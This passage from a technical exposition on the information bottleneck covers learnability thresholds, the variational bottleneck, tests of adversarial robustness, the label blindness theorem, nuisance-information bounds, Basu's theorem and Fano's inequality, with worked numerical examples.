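For β up to 1/0.64 = 1.5625, L is never negative, so the empty representation is optimal. Above that value, even a slight dependence on X makes L negative.

Above the threshold, L is the average of g(u) − βg(0.8u), which is smallest at two opposite values, u and −u. Using both equally often fits a fair bit, so the best Z is a copy of X with its own flip rate δ = (1 − u)/2. *On the Cardinality of Optimal Representations in the Binary-Source Information Bottleneck* (2026) proves that two values of Z are enough for any two-valued input, fair or not. Armstrong gives the two quantities for this encoder:

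I(X;Z) = 1 − h(δ)

I(Z;Y) = 1 − h(0.1 + 0.8δ)

Setting the derivative of L to zero yields

log((1 − δ)/δ) = 0.8β log((0.9 − 0.8δ)/(0.1 + 0.8δ))

At β = 2 the solution is δ ≈ 0.054, which makes both sides of the equation 4.13 in base-2 logarithms. Then h(0.054) = 0.303 and h(0.143) = 0.593, so Z keeps 0.70 of the 1 bit in X and 0.41 of the 0.53 bits that X carries about Y. The loss is −0.118, which is lower than −0.062 for an exact copy of X and 0 for the empty representation.

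| β | Flip rate δ of the best Z | I(X;Z), bits | I(Z;Y), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1.56 | 50% (empty) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 29% | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 5.4% | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.015% | 0.998 | 0.531 |
| limit of infinite β | 0 | 1 | 0.531 |

At β = 5 the representation loses only about 0.0004 bits of information about the target. With one strong feature and finitely many groups, the loss of sufficiency matters mostly near the threshold.

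### Thresholds for learning anything

Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) studied this threshold in general in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*. They call a problem learnable at β if some representation achieves a lower loss than the empty one, and they prove that a problem learnable at one β is learnable at every larger β. The threshold is the inverse of the supremum of I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) over all encoders. In the example, the threshold is 1/0.64.

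They also give an upper bound on the threshold from any subset Ω of the inputs:

β₀(Ω) = (1/p(Ω) − 1) / (Σᵧ p(y|Ω)²/p(y) − 1)

With Ω as the inputs where X = 1, the bound is (2 − 1)/(1.64 − 1) = 1.5625, which is the exact value. In general, the bound is low when some subset of the inputs is large and has confident labels that are rare elsewhere. A network under a heavy penalty starts by learning such a subset.

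Wu and colleagues trained networks to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy was no better than guessing below β = 3.25 and rose sharply above it. For two balanced classes that can be told apart perfectly, the formula gives a threshold of 1/(1 − 0.4)² ≈ 2.8, somewhat lower than the one they observed. With heavier noise they saw thresholds near 500. Someone who sets β by habit, at 10 say, could therefore get an empty representation from a noisy dataset and wrongly conclude that the inputs contain no information about the label.

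When the input has several features, each may have its own threshold. For jointly Gaussian X and Y, the problem splits into independent pairs of coordinates with correlations ρᵢ. Coordinate i enters the representation only when β exceeds 1/ρᵢ², a known result that Tavakoli and Bose (2026) restate in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* A feature with correlation 0.8 enters at β ≈ 1.56, like the bit above, and one with correlation 0.3 enters at about 11. At β = 5, the representation omits the weaker feature, even though that feature is informative about the target.

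### The variational information bottleneck

Neither term of L is easy to compute for a neural network. I(X;Z) requires p(z), an average over every possible input, and I(Z;Y) requires the true p(y|z). Weingarten and colleagues recount that Amjad and Geiger pointed out in 2020 that, for a network without noise, I(X;Z) is infinite when inputs are continuous, and the loss is piecewise constant in the weights when inputs are discrete, so gradient descent can't use it to improve the weights.

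Alemi and colleagues solved both problems with a noisy encoder and two substitutes. The encoder computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of Z and adds Gaussian noise accordingly. A second network q(y|z), the decoder, stands in for p(y|z), and a fixed distribution r(z), usually a standard Gaussian, stands in for p(z). Because a divergence is never negative, each substitute gives a bound:

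I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(Y|Z)]

I(X;Z) ≤ E[D(p(Z|X)‖r)]

The entropy H(Y) is a constant, so training can ignore it. What remains is the loss of the variational information bottleneck, or VIB:

J = E[−log q(Y|Z)] + λE[D(p(Z|X)‖r)]

The first part is the usual classifier cross-entropy. The second is easy to compute because, for a Gaussian coordinate and a standard Gaussian r, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

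Tavakoli and Bose give the exact gap in each bound. The cross-entropy exceeds H(Y|Z) by the average divergence between the true p(Y|z) and the decoder's q(Y|z), and the penalty exceeds I(X;Z) by D(p(Z)‖r). Minimising J therefore minimises the true loss L plus these two excesses, so the encoder that minimises J need not minimise L.

In one example, X is a fair bit, Y = X, the encoder is a one-coordinate Gaussian and the decoder is perfect. Minimizing the exact loss keeps the full bit at every β above 1. To separate the two values of X, the encoder must produce two bell curves, whose mixture does not match the single bell curve r. At β = 2, the best encoder with two curves of equal width has means of ±0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its penalty is 1 bit, but because the curves overlap, it carries only 0.85 bits about X, and therefore about the label. Moving the curves further apart would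 recover the rest, but it would raise the penalty by more than the added label information would lower the loss. The target information is lost because of the mismatch with r, not because of any property of the data.

A weak decoder has a similar effect on the other term, since bits that the decoder cannot use add as much to the penalty as any others but do not improve prediction. *Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives* (2020) lists a loose bound, which understates the benefit of Z, among the causes of posterior collapse in variational autoencoders, models that reconstruct their own input under the same kind of penalty. When a coordinate collapses, the encoder sets μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, so the coordinate is pure noise and its penalty is zero. Collapse affects some coordinates and not others. In one experiment of *λ-VAE* (2026), 378 of 512 coordinates had collapsed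 because a strong decoder could predict each pixel from its neighbours and ignored Z.

Classifiers with a VIB penalty collapse too. On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues found that error rose sharply once λ passed about 0.01 (β below about 100), where Z held less than the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. With noiseless labels, minimizing the exact loss would keep all ten classes down to β = 1. Tavakoli and Bose compared VIB networks on four image datasets with a two-stage method, which trains an encoder without any penalty, freezes it, and fits a small compressor and decoder for each of eight values of λ. In theory, the first stage loses no relevant information if the frozen representation is sufficient. The two-stage method averaged 65.6% accuracy against 57.3% for the VIB networks, with most of the advantage at strong compression, where the VIB networks collapsed. So under a heavy penalty,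 a VIB network discards some information that a better training procedure would have kept at the same λ.

*Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026) describes a practical dilemma in which a tight variational bottleneck keeps the dominant features but drops subtle informative ones, while a loose one lets noise through. Minimizing the exact loss also drops some subtle features, as the Gaussian thresholds show. Keeping noise, however, is a failure of the approximation or the training, because a representation that minimizes the exact loss never stores detail that leaves the posterior unchanged.

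### Reported gains and later tests

Alemi and colleagues reported that the penalty improved generalisation. On MNIST their network had an error rate of 1.13%, against 1.38% for the same kind of network without a penalty and 1.34% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. On ImageNet they started from the features of a network that already reached 80.4% accuracy and retrained the top layers. With λ = 0.01 (β = 100) they got 80.12% while storing about 45 bits per image. Without the penalty, the noisy network stored over 10,000 bits and reached 78.87%, and a network without noise reached 78.75%.

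These gains are small, and the winning representations were not minimal. The best MNIST results came with 10 to 100 bits where 3.3 suffice, and the 45 bits used on ImageNet are over four times what a thousand classes require. In later work, Weingarten and colleagues repeated the ImageNet set-up with a different base network, and VIB reduced accuracy. They proposed a new bound that recovers much of the lost accuracy. The bound, which they call tighter, is tighter only than a VIB loss without the constant H(Y). Since constants do not affect training, the new term works as a reward for less confident predictions.

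Alemi and colleagues also claimed that VIB makes networks more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to fool a classifier. They tried to make ImageNet networks label 30 photographs as a soccer ball. The attack succeeded on all 30 with the ordinary networks but on only 17 with the VIB network, where it needed much larger changes. They attributed this to the VIB network mapping each image to a spread of values, so small idiosyncratic changes rarely get through the bottleneck.

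*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021), co-written by Alemi, retested the robustness of VIB networks. Against a one-step attack on MNIST, they again looked far more robust than ordinary networks. But their accuracy stayed above 10% even when the attacker could turn every image solid grey. Since no classifier can beat guessing on such images, this suggested that the attack was missing adversarial examples that existed. A 40-step attack with enough random restarts reduced accuracy to zero. The networks had looked robust because their gradients were uninformative to the one-step attack. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks scored zero under the strongest attacks. Some networks trained with a related bottleneck did better, but the results varied widely with the random seed and the best reached 15.8%.

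Weingarten and colleagues still reported robustness gains in 2024. However, their image tests used the one-step attack and the optimisation attack from the original paper, not the stronger combination. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) continues to cite adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked examples, as the strongest baseline defence.

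Korshunova and colleagues also tested the theory on a small problem. The label is +1 or −1, and the input has two numbers. The sign of x₁ always matches the label, and the sign of x₂ matches it 90% of the time. Since x₁ determines the label, for any β above 1 the representation that minimizes the exact loss stores only one bit, the sign of x₁. Their trained VIB classifier kept using x₂ as well, and an attacker could fool it by shifting x₂ by 1. They list gradient descent, the approximate loss and the competition between its two terms as possible causes, but do not determine which is responsible.

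## Why information independent of the target is left out, and when it is not

A representation that minimises the bottleneck loss for shape holds nothing about colour. For deterministic targets, Yang and colleagues proved a version of the general claim that a minimal sufficient representation keeps nothing independent of the target. Their theorem is true, although one step of the published proof is false. The general claim fails for noisy targets, because some bits are independent of the target but every minimal sufficient representation still has to store them.

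### The strict label blindness theorem

Yang and colleagues study detectors that should reject any input whose label never occurred in training, such as a disease nobody had described when the dataset was made. Some of these detectors learn only from a surrogate target that needs no labels, and the theorem gives a condition under which those detectors must fail.

Suppose the input X consists of two independent parts, X₁ and X₂, so that I(X₁;X₂) = 0. Suppose X₁ determines the target, so that H(Y|X₁) = 0. Let Z be sufficient for Y and minimise L = I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y). Then

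I(X₂;Z) = 0

Yang and colleagues call this strict label blindness, because a classifier given only Z can do no better than guess at a label that depends on X₂ alone. In the running example, X₁ is the shape and X₂ is the colour.

A proof takes four steps. Because Z is minimal and the target is deterministic, Z stores H(Y) bits and all of them are predictive:

I(X;Z|Y) = 0

Because X₂ is part of the input, the chain rule splits this quantity into I(X₂;Z|Y) + I(X₁;Z|X₂,Y). Neither term can be negative, so both are zero:

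I(X₂;Z|Y) = 0

Because X₁ determines Y, and X₁ is independent of X₂,

I(X₂;Y) = 0

Finally, knowing Y as well as Z cannot reduce the information about X₂, so the chain rule gives

I(X₂;Z) ≤ I(X₂;Z,Y) = I(X₂;Y) + I(X₂;Z|Y) = 0

The proof uses the independence of the two parts only to show that X₂ is independent of Y, so the theorem holds under that weaker assumption. For example, let the target be whether the shape is a circle. Suppose squares are red or yellow with equal probability, stars are green or blue with equal probability, and circles and triangles come in all four colours equally often. Colour now depends on shape but is still independent of the target, so a minimal sufficient representation contains no information about colour.

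The proof also covers random encoders, whereas Yang and colleagues assume that the input determines Z. With a deterministic target, weakening the penalty does not make a minimiser keep information about X₂ at any finite β. When β is below 1, every minimiser of the loss is empty and so holds nothing about X₂. At β = 1, every minimiser satisfies I(X;Z|Y) = 0, which is all the proof needs.

Yang and colleagues prove that the choice of training data cannot bring the discarded information back, as long as that choice depends on X₂ alone. For example, if someone trains only on red and yellow shapes, the four shapes remain equally common within each colour, so shape and colour are still independent and the theorem applies to the smaller dataset too.

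Selecting inputs by shape and colour together can make the two dependent, and Yang and colleagues warn against confusing this with selecting on only one of them. Removing only the red circles leaves fifteen inputs, in which shape and colour share about 0.07 bits, so a minimal sufficient representation of the shape holds that much information about colour. Keeping only red circles, yellow squares, green triangles and blue stars makes it hold all 2 bits. People usually choose a photograph's subject and background together, so real datasets are likely to contain dependences of this kind.

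### A budget for leaks

The theorem concerns representations that are exactly minimal. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) had already bounded how much information any sufficient representation can contain about a nuisance. It defines a nuisance N as a variable that affects the input but is independent of the target, I(N;Y) = 0. Lighting and camera position are typical nuisances when the target is the object in a photograph.

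Suppose that N reaches Z only through X. By the chain rule and the data processing inequality,

I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N) = I(Z;Y,N) ≤ I(X;Z)

Since N and Y are independent, H(Y|N) = H(Y), and therefore

I(Z;Y|N) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z,N) ≥ H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = I(Z;Y)

If Z is sufficient, I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Y). Putting the pieces together gives

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y)

The right-hand side is the number of bits that Z stores beyond those that predict the target, and Z cannot hold more than that about any nuisance. The representation that records the shape and whether the colour is warm or cool stores 3 bits, of which 2 are predictive, so it can hold at most 1 bit about the colour. It holds exactly 1 bit, so it reaches the limit.

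In that example every excess bit has to be about colour, since the input contains nothing else. If the input also had a size and a texture, and colour, size and texture were independent of one another and of the shape, the excess bit could be about any of the three or be divided among them. The total would still be at most 1 bit, because the three together are also a nuisance.

The label blindness theorem covers the case where the budget is zero, and large trained networks are far from it. The ImageNet network of Alemi and colleagues stored about 45 bits per image, while naming one of a thousand classes takes about 10. If the 45-bit figure is accurate, the bound allows about 35 bits of information on backgrounds, lighting and camera angles.

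The bound assumes that the representation is sufficient. Achille and Soatto restated it for any representation in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017), and in that form it is false. A representation that records only the colour stores 2 bits, and I(X;Y) is also 2 bits, so the bound would require it to hold no information about the colour, but it holds all 2 bits. For representations that may be insufficient, the derivation supports only I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), where the right-hand side is the superfluous information I(X;Z|Y).

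The bound is close to an equality for at least one nuisance. Achille and Soatto show that, for a discrete target, one can always write the input as X = f(Y,N) with N independent of Y. For an input that is a single number, N can be its rank within its class, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The label and the rank together determine the input, so I(Z;Y,N) = I(X;Z), and

I(Z;N) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) − ε

Here ε = I(Z;Y|N) − I(X;Y), which lies between 0 and H(Y|X). If the target is a deterministic function of X, ε is zero and all the excess information is about this nuisance. From this Achille and Soatto derive their main result on invariance, that a sufficient representation contains no information about any nuisance if and only if it is minimal. This result is correct for deterministic targets.

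### What a minimal representation holds about any other variable

When the target is noisy, the amount of target-independent information that a minimal sufficient representation can keep is at most H(T*|Y), where T* is the posterior map. This budget is often above zero, so the representation may keep some of this information, but finding out whether it does requires calculating the exact amount.

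Let N be any variable that reaches Z only through X, whether or not it is independent of the target. The argument that gave I(Z;Y′) = I(T*;Y′) for a later label Y′ needs nothing more than this, so a minimal sufficient Z satisfies

I(N;Z) = I(N;T*)

A minimal sufficient representation therefore contains exactly as much information about N as the posterior does. It leaves N out if and only if N is independent of T*, which is a stronger condition than independence from Y.

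When N is a feature of the input, p(Y|N=n) is the average of the posteriors p(Y|x) over inputs with N=n. N is independent of Y only if this average is the same for every n, but it is independent of T* only if the whole distribution of posteriors is the same for every n.

Suppose that half of the daytime photographs in a collection show wolves and the other half show dogs, and that the same is true of the night-time photographs. The time of day is then independent of the label. Suppose also that the posterior probability of "wolf" given the photograph is 0 or 1 for every daytime photograph and 0.1 or 0.9 for every night-time one. The time of day can then be determined from the exact posterior, so a minimal sufficient representation, which must preserve the posterior, also contains the time of day.

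### An independent bit that has to stay

The noisy binary target with posteriors 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, occurring with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, shows the effect in its simplest form. Let A record whether the input is a toss-up (posterior 0.5) or a clear case. Toss-ups are equally common under both labels, so A is a nuisance in Achille and Soatto's sense. Yet T* determines A, so every minimal sufficient Z holds

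I(A;Z) = I(A;T*) = H(A) = 1 bit

This is within the budget of 1.23 bits, so the bound holds. The slogan does not.

A representation Z that is independent of A loses more than half of the input's information about the label. Half of the inputs behind any value of z are toss-ups, with a posterior of 0.5. The other half are clear cases with an average posterior between 0.1 and 0.9, so p(Y=1|z) has to lie between 0.3 and 0.7. This limits I(Z;Y) to 1 − h(0.7) ≈ 0.12 bits, compared with 0.27 bits for a sufficient representation. Z reaches the limit if it stores the more likely label for clear cases and a coin flip for toss-ups.

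Achille and Soatto nevertheless conclude, without restricting the target, that minimising the bottleneck loss gives a sufficient invariant representation in the limit where the penalty vanishes (β → ∞ in the convention used here). They remark that H(Y|X) is usually zero, or at least much smaller than I(X;Z), so one can generally ignore ε. But a negligible ε only makes the bound tight, and does not make the right-hand side zero.

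Their own equation even yields a minimum leak. Since ε is at most H(Y|X), and a minimal sufficient Z stores H(T*) bits, Z holds at least

H(T*) − I(X;Y) − H(Y|X) = H(T*) − H(Y)

bits about the nuisance they construct. For the three posteriors this is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits. In the earlier example of 1,024 inputs, each with its own error rate below 1%, H(Y|X) is under 0.1 bits and Z stores 10, so Achille and Soatto's condition for ignoring ε holds comfortably. The minimum leak is 10 − 1 = 9 bits.

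A weaker claim still holds under noise. Achille and Soatto call a sufficient representation maximally insensitive to a nuisance N if no other sufficient representation contains less information about N. Every sufficient Z determines T*, so I(N;Z) is at least I(N;T*), and a minimal Z attains this lower bound for every nuisance. Conversely, if Z is not minimal, let N be the rank of the input among inputs with the same posterior. This rank is independent of T* and Y, so T* contains no information about it, while Z contains I(X;Z|T*) bits. A sufficient representation is therefore minimal exactly when it is maximally insensitive to every nuisance. Zero information about a nuisance is guaranteed only under further conditions.

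When the target is noisy, Z carries the most information about N in the limit β → ∞, and a finite β reduces this leak. At finite β every minimiser of L depends on the input only through its group, so I(N;Z) is at most I(N;T*) and can be much less. For the three posteriors, a numerical solution gives an empty representation up to β ≈ 3.1. Between 3.1 and about 4, the best Z has two values, one for each likely label, and toss-ups go to either with equal probability, so Z is independent of A. Above about 4, a third value appears, mainly for toss-ups, and Z begins to carry information about A. In the example of 1,024 inputs, a moderate β leaves little more than the label, so there is hardly any leak.

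### Conditions under which the slogan holds

A minimal sufficient representation Z leaves out information independent of the target Y when, for example, Y is a deterministic function of the input. The minimal sufficient statistic T* is then a one-to-one recoding of Y, so I(N;Z) = I(N;Y) for every N that is related to Z only through the input. If a feature is only approximately independent of Y and shares 0.05 bits with it, the feature also shares exactly 0.05 bits with Z.

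Dubois and colleagues rely on this condition too. For deterministic labels, they characterise minimal sufficient representations as the sufficient ones from which no predictor can tell apart inputs with the same label. They note that the assumption generally holds in a dataset where each example occurs once, with one label, but may not hold in the world. If annotators split evenly over whether a photograph shows a wolf or a husky, the dataset still contains only one answer. A representation that is minimal for the recorded labels does not need to store the ambiguity bit, but it must encode the recorded answer. To be sufficient for the labels of new photographs, a representation must store the ambiguity instead.

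The other condition is that the nuisance N is independent of T*, in which case the rule gives I(N;Z) = 0 however noisy the target is. Checking this independence in the wolf example would require comparing the spread of posteriors by day and by night, for instance with histograms of a well-calibrated classifier's predicted probabilities. Comparing label frequencies would not be enough.

### Basu's theorem

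Statisticians faced the same problem long before neural networks, with an unknown parameter in the role of Y. They call a statistic ancillary if its distribution doesn't depend on the parameter, so an ancillary statistic is a nuisance computable from the data. Lehmann and Scholz note in *Ancillarity* that Fisher, who named the concept, saw that such statistics carry no information about the parameter by themselves but can be very useful together with other data.

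Lehmann and Scholz give an example close to the ambiguity bit. One of two workers is picked at random, with equal chances, to carry out a measurement. Who did the work has no bearing on the quantity measured, but if one worker is much more careful, a sensible analyst considers who did it when judging the result. Lehmann and Scholz add that every model with an ancillary statistic has this form. The statistic can be thought of as drawn first, by a lottery with known odds that selects which experiment produces the data. In the three-posterior example, the lottery selects between an experiment that yields 0.53 bits about the label and one that yields none.

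Minimal sufficient statistics differ greatly in how much ancillary information they retain. When n measurements are scattered around an unknown centre, the differences between them are ancillary, because moving the centre shifts all the measurements equally. If the scatter follows a normal distribution with known spread, the minimal sufficient statistic is the average, which keeps none of the differences. If it follows a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, the minimal sufficient statistic is the whole sorted list of measurements, which keeps every gap between neighbours.

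Basu (1955), in *On Statistics Independent of a Complete Sufficient Statistic*, proved that a boundedly complete sufficient statistic T is independent of every ancillary statistic V, so T retains nothing ancillary. T is boundedly complete if the only bounded function of T that averages to zero under every value of the parameter is zero itself.

The proof starts with q(T), the probability that V lies in some set given T. This probability doesn't depend on the parameter, because T is sufficient. The average of q(T) is the overall probability of the set, which is a constant c for every value of the parameter because V is ancillary. So q(T) − c averages to zero for every value of the parameter, and because T is complete, it must be zero. Knowing T therefore doesn't change the probability of any event about V.

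When the target has finitely many labels and the posterior map has finitely many groups, T* is complete exactly when no posterior, written as a list of label probabilities, is a linear combination of the others. This requires that there be no more groups than labels. T* is complete for deterministic targets, which have one group for each label, but not for the three-posterior target, because (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1). In that example, the ambiguity bit, which equals 1 for clear cases and −1 for toss-ups, averages to zero under both labels.

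When a binary target has only the posteriors 0.1 and 0.9, any feature of the input that is independent of the target is also independent of the minimal sufficient representation, even though the target is noisy and the representation stores 0.47 superfluous bits. Noise alone therefore does not make such features leak into the representation. They can leak only when the posteriors are linearly dependent, and even then they do not always leak. Lehmann and Scholz point out that bounded completeness is sufficient but not necessary for this independence, since in some models without it the only ancillary statistics are constants.

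Basu's theorem covers only nuisances that are functions of the input. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease and a test gives the wrong result 10% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill. The input X is the test result and the target Y is the disease. The posterior probability of disease is 0.5 after a positive result and 0.012 after a negative one, so T* has two values and is complete. Let E record whether the test was wrong. E affects the result and is independent of the disease. But half of the positive results are wrong, against about 1% of the negative ones, so the result carries 0.21 bits of information about E, and so does a minimal sufficient representation. Basu's theorem does not apply because the result alone does not determine whether the test was wrong.

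The table collects these cases, in bits. In every row N is independent of the target.

| Target | Nuisance N | Budget of a minimal Z, H(T*\|Y) | What a minimal Z holds about N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Colour | 0 | 0 |
| Posteriors 0.1 and 0.9, equally common | Any feature of the input that is independent of Y | 0.47 | 0 |
| Posteriors 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | Whether the input is a toss-up | 1.23 | 1 |
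| Rotation, when half of the photographs show a plain ball | Whether the photograph shows a ball | 1 | 1 |
| Disease, predicted from a test result | Whether the test was wrong | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Basu's 1955 paper also contained a partial converse, that a statistic independent of a sufficient statistic must be ancillary. The original proof had a flaw, and Basu repaired the result in 1958 by adding a condition called connectedness (*Maximal Ancillarity, Semiparametric Efficiency, and the Elimination of Nuisances*, 2026). Deterministic targets violate this condition. Once the label is fixed, T* is constant, so every feature is trivially independent of it, including features that reveal the label. This problem does not arise when the label is random and independence is required over all labels together. *A Bayesian Variation of Basu's Theorem and its Ramification in Statistical Inference* (2024)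 develops Basu's theorem for a random parameter, which is the setting of a surrogate target with a known distribution.

### Independent of the target but not irrelevant to it

A part of the input can be independent of the target on its own and still be needed to determine it. Suppose the input is two independent fair bits, A and B, and the target Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. Y is 1 half of the time whatever the value of A, so A is independent of Y, and the same is true of B. Together, A and B determine Y.

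The target Y is a deterministic function of A and B, so a minimal sufficient Z is a copy of Y. As the theorem requires, Z contains no information about either bit individually. Yet deleting A from the input reduces the information about the target from 1 bit to 0. Testing each feature separately and removing those independent of the label would remove both bits and lose all information about the target. Both bits are nuisances by Achille and Soatto's definition, but their informal description of a nuisance as something not informative for the task does not fit, because each bit is informative once the other is known.

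As with the sum of shape and colour numbers modulo 4, Z alone gives no information about A, so I(A;Z) = 0. But anyone who knows either A or B can use Z to work out the other, so I(A;Z|B) = 1.

Here the leakage budget limits the information a representation holds about A and about B separately, but not the sum of the two. A representation that keeps the whole input stores 2 bits, of which 1 is predictive, so its budget is 1 bit. It holds 1 bit about A and 1 bit about B, each within the budget, but the total is twice the budget. The total stayed within the budget in the earlier example because colour, size and texture were jointly independent of the shape. A and B are each independent of Y, but the pair is not.

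Composition is the rule that if A is independent of B and independent of Y, then A is independent of the pair (B, Y). It does not hold in general, and exclusive-or is a counterexample. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) treats Basu's theorem as a way around this gap, with bounded completeness replacing a composition-type step that the general rules lack.

Lehmann and Scholz describe a related example from statistics. Each of n trials has four possible outcomes, arranged in a two-by-two table. The parameter moves probability between the diagonal and the other two cells without changing the probability of any row or column. The row totals and the column totals are each ancillary, but together they carry information about the parameter.

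Exact independence of this kind is easily lost. If B equals 1 in 60% of cases instead of half, and A is still fair, then A shares 0.03 bits with Y and the same amount with a minimal sufficient Z.

Exclusive-or is also a counterexample to a step in the published proof of the label blindness theorem. Yang and colleagues sort the candidates for Z into those that depend only on X₁, only on X₂, or on both, and claim that any Z that depends on both must have I(X₂;Z) > 0. But if X₁ and X₂ are fair bits, Z = X₁ xor X₂ depends on both and I(X₂;Z) = 0. The sum of the shape number and the colour number, modulo 4, is the same counterexample with four values.

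Neither of those representations is sufficient for a target that X₁ determines, but requiring sufficiency does not make the step valid. Let X₁ consist of two fair bits, the target Y and another bit W, and let Z = (Y, W xor X₂). This Z contains the target and depends on both parts of the input, yet it contains no information about X₂. It is ruled out by its size, since it stores 2 bits where 1 is enough.

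Later in the proof, Yang and colleagues use another form of the same false inference, that I(X₂;Z) = 0 implies H(Z|X₁) = 0. The argument needs only a weaker statement, which is true: a Z that holds information about X₂ cannot be a function of X₁, so H(Z|X₁) > 0. Suppose such a Z is sufficient and minimal. If the encoder has no randomness of its own, minimality requires H(Z) = H(Y), so I(X₁;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X₁) is less than H(Y). But Z carries H(Y) bits about the target because it is sufficient, and X₁ determines the target, so I(X₁;Z) must be at least H(Y). This contradiction proves the theorem for encoders without randomness. The chain-rule proof, which doesn't sort representations by what they depend on, proves it for encoders with randomness.

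## How much a later label can be predicted

The rule I(N;Z) = I(N;T*), which holds for every minimal sufficient representation Z, covers downstream labels too. For a label Y′ it becomes

I(Z;Y′) = I(T*;Y′)

For a deterministic target Y, the right-hand side is I(Y;Y′), which does not involve the input. Anyone who knows the joint distribution of the target and the later label can therefore compute, before training, how many bits a minimal sufficient representation will hold about that label.

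A sufficient Z that is not minimal may hold more information about a later label than a minimal sufficient Z does, and a Z that minimises the bottleneck loss at a finite β may hold less.

### Four later labels for one target

Suppose again that the target is the shape, so that Z is the shape. Whether the object has corners is a function of the shape, so Z predicts it perfectly. Whether the object is a circle or red (or both) depends on both shape and colour. Z determines the answer for circles, but for any other shape the best guess is "no", which is wrong for the quarter of them that are red. A label that combines the shape with whether the colour is warm or cool is finer than the target. Z determines the shape, but a guess at the warmth has only a 50% chance of being right. Colour is independent of the target, so Z does not help predict it.

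| Later label Y′ | Bits in the input, I(X;Y′) | Bits in Z, I(Y;Y′) | Best accuracy from Z | Accuracy of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has corners | 0.81 | 0.81 | 100% | 75% |
| Is a circle or red | 0.99 | 0.38 | 81% | 56% |
| Shape, with warm or cool | 3 | 2 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Colour | 2 | 0 | 25% | 25% |

The shortfall in each row is H(Y′|Y), the uncertainty about the later label that remains after learning the target. This holds whenever the input determines both the target and the later label.

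When the target Y is noisy, Z can have more information about a later label Y′ than Y does. If the input determines Y′, then Y adds no information about Y′ once T* is known, and the data processing inequality gives I(T*;Y′) ≥ I(Y;Y′). The extreme case is the ambiguity bit, which records whether an input is a toss-up, because Z determines this bit while Y has no information about it. If the later label is a function of a noisy Y, it is also noisy, and Z predicts it exactly as well as the input does.

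The value of I(Y;Y′) depends on the population where one uses the representation. Suppose a network learns to tell wolves from dogs in photographs, with equal numbers of each, and 80% of the wolves but only 20% of the dogs stand in snow. A minimal sufficient Z encodes only the species, so it carries 0.28 bits of information about snow and predicts it with 80% accuracy. In a later collection where half the animals of each species stand in snow, the same Z carries no information about snow and accuracy falls to 50%, even though the snow is just as visible in the photographs.

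Gidaris and colleagues trained a network to predict how each photograph had been rotated. They chose the rotation without regard to what the photograph showed, so it was independent of the class. If the rotation were always clear from the image, a minimal sufficient representation for it would leave a classifier guessing among the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with 10% accuracy. Classifiers trained on the network's frozen blocks did far better, so trained features can hold far more than the minimum.

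### Twenty groups of five

CIFAR-100 is a natural dataset for testing how well a later label can be predicted when it is finer than the target. Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton collected 600 small photographs for each of 100 classes and sorted the classes into 20 groups of five. One group, large carnivores, contains bear, leopard, lion, tiger and wolf.

Suppose the target is a photograph's group and the later label is its class. Each photograph has one group, so the target is deterministic and a minimal sufficient Z stores log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. Identifying the class takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, so Z holds about 65% of the bits needed. But a classifier that uses only Z can be right at most 20% of the time, because each group contains five equally common classes and Z doesn't distinguish between them.

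Which classes such a classifier confuses depends only on the grouping. Z always distinguishes trains from streetcars, which look alike but belong to different groups of vehicles, but it cannot distinguish trains from bicycles, because they share a group.

### From missing bits to errors

Fano's inequality converts the uncertainty that remains about a label into a minimum error rate. If the label has n possible values and one guesses it from Z with error probability Pₑ, then

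h(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(n − 1) ≥ H(Y′|Z) = H(Y′) − I(Z;Y′)

where h(p) is again the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability p. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it with two questions. To remove whatever uncertainty a guess leaves, ask whether the guess was right, which resolves at most h(Pₑ) bits. If it was wrong, as happens a fraction Pₑ of the time, n − 1 values remain, and telling them apart takes at most log₂(n − 1) bits. The data processing inequality does the rest, since a guess made from Z cannot leave less uncertainty than Z does.

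For CIFAR-100, n is 100 and H(Y′|Z) = 6.64 − 4.32 = 2.32 bits. The smallest Pₑ that satisfies the inequality is about 0.23. Fano's inequality thus guarantees an error of at least 23%, while the true minimum is 80%. A common simplification, which replaces h(Pₑ) by 1 bit and n − 1 by n, gives

Pₑ ≥ 1 − (I(Z;Y′) + 1)/log₂ n

and a still weaker guarantee of 20% error (the match with the 20% accuracy is a coincidence).

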